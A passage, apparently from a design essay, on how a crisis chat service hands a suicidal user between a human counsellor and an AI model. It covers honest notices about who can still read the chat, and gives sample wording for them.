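Ines may refuse the counsellor or ask Dana to leave. One reason to accept her answer is that an unwanted operator learns little and may drive her out of the chat, but she has also said she will die tonight. A service can handle the conversation and the emergency response separately. Dana can stop writing when Ines asks her to, and the model can resume and keep offering a crisis line, but Dana doesn't have to promise that nobody will call for help. If Dana keeps reading the chat, the service has to tell Ines, who would otherwise think she was alone with the model again.

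> *Illustrative wording:* Dana has stopped writing, as you asked. The AI will answer you now. Dana can still read this chat and may call for help if she believes your life is in immediate danger.

Some people will close the window when they read this notice. A softer notice might keep them there, but only by hiding that someone they had just asked to leave is still reading.

If the conversation with Dana goes well, the service can close the chat or return it to the model. Closing it makes clear to Ines that Dana has gone, but may leave her alone in the middle of the night with nowhere to write. Returning it lets her keep writing, but she might assume the model has Dana's judgement. Returning the chat seems better if a line on the screen marks the change and Dana leaves the model a note of what she and Ines agreed.

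Ines should be able to read that note. She could correct a mistake before the model relied on it, and she would know what information it had. Clinicians may object that showing her a frank risk assessment could upset her or discourage staff from writing candidly. The service can keep the assessment in a separate record and share only the practical part, such as the safety plan and the time of the next call.

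> *Illustrative wording:* Dana has left, and you are talking to the AI again. It can see the plan you and Dana made, and you can read or change that plan here. You can ask for a counsellor again by typing "counsellor".

The last sentence is another promise, so if no counsellor will be on duty at three in the morning, the service should leave it out and give Ines the number of a crisis line that is staffed at that hour.
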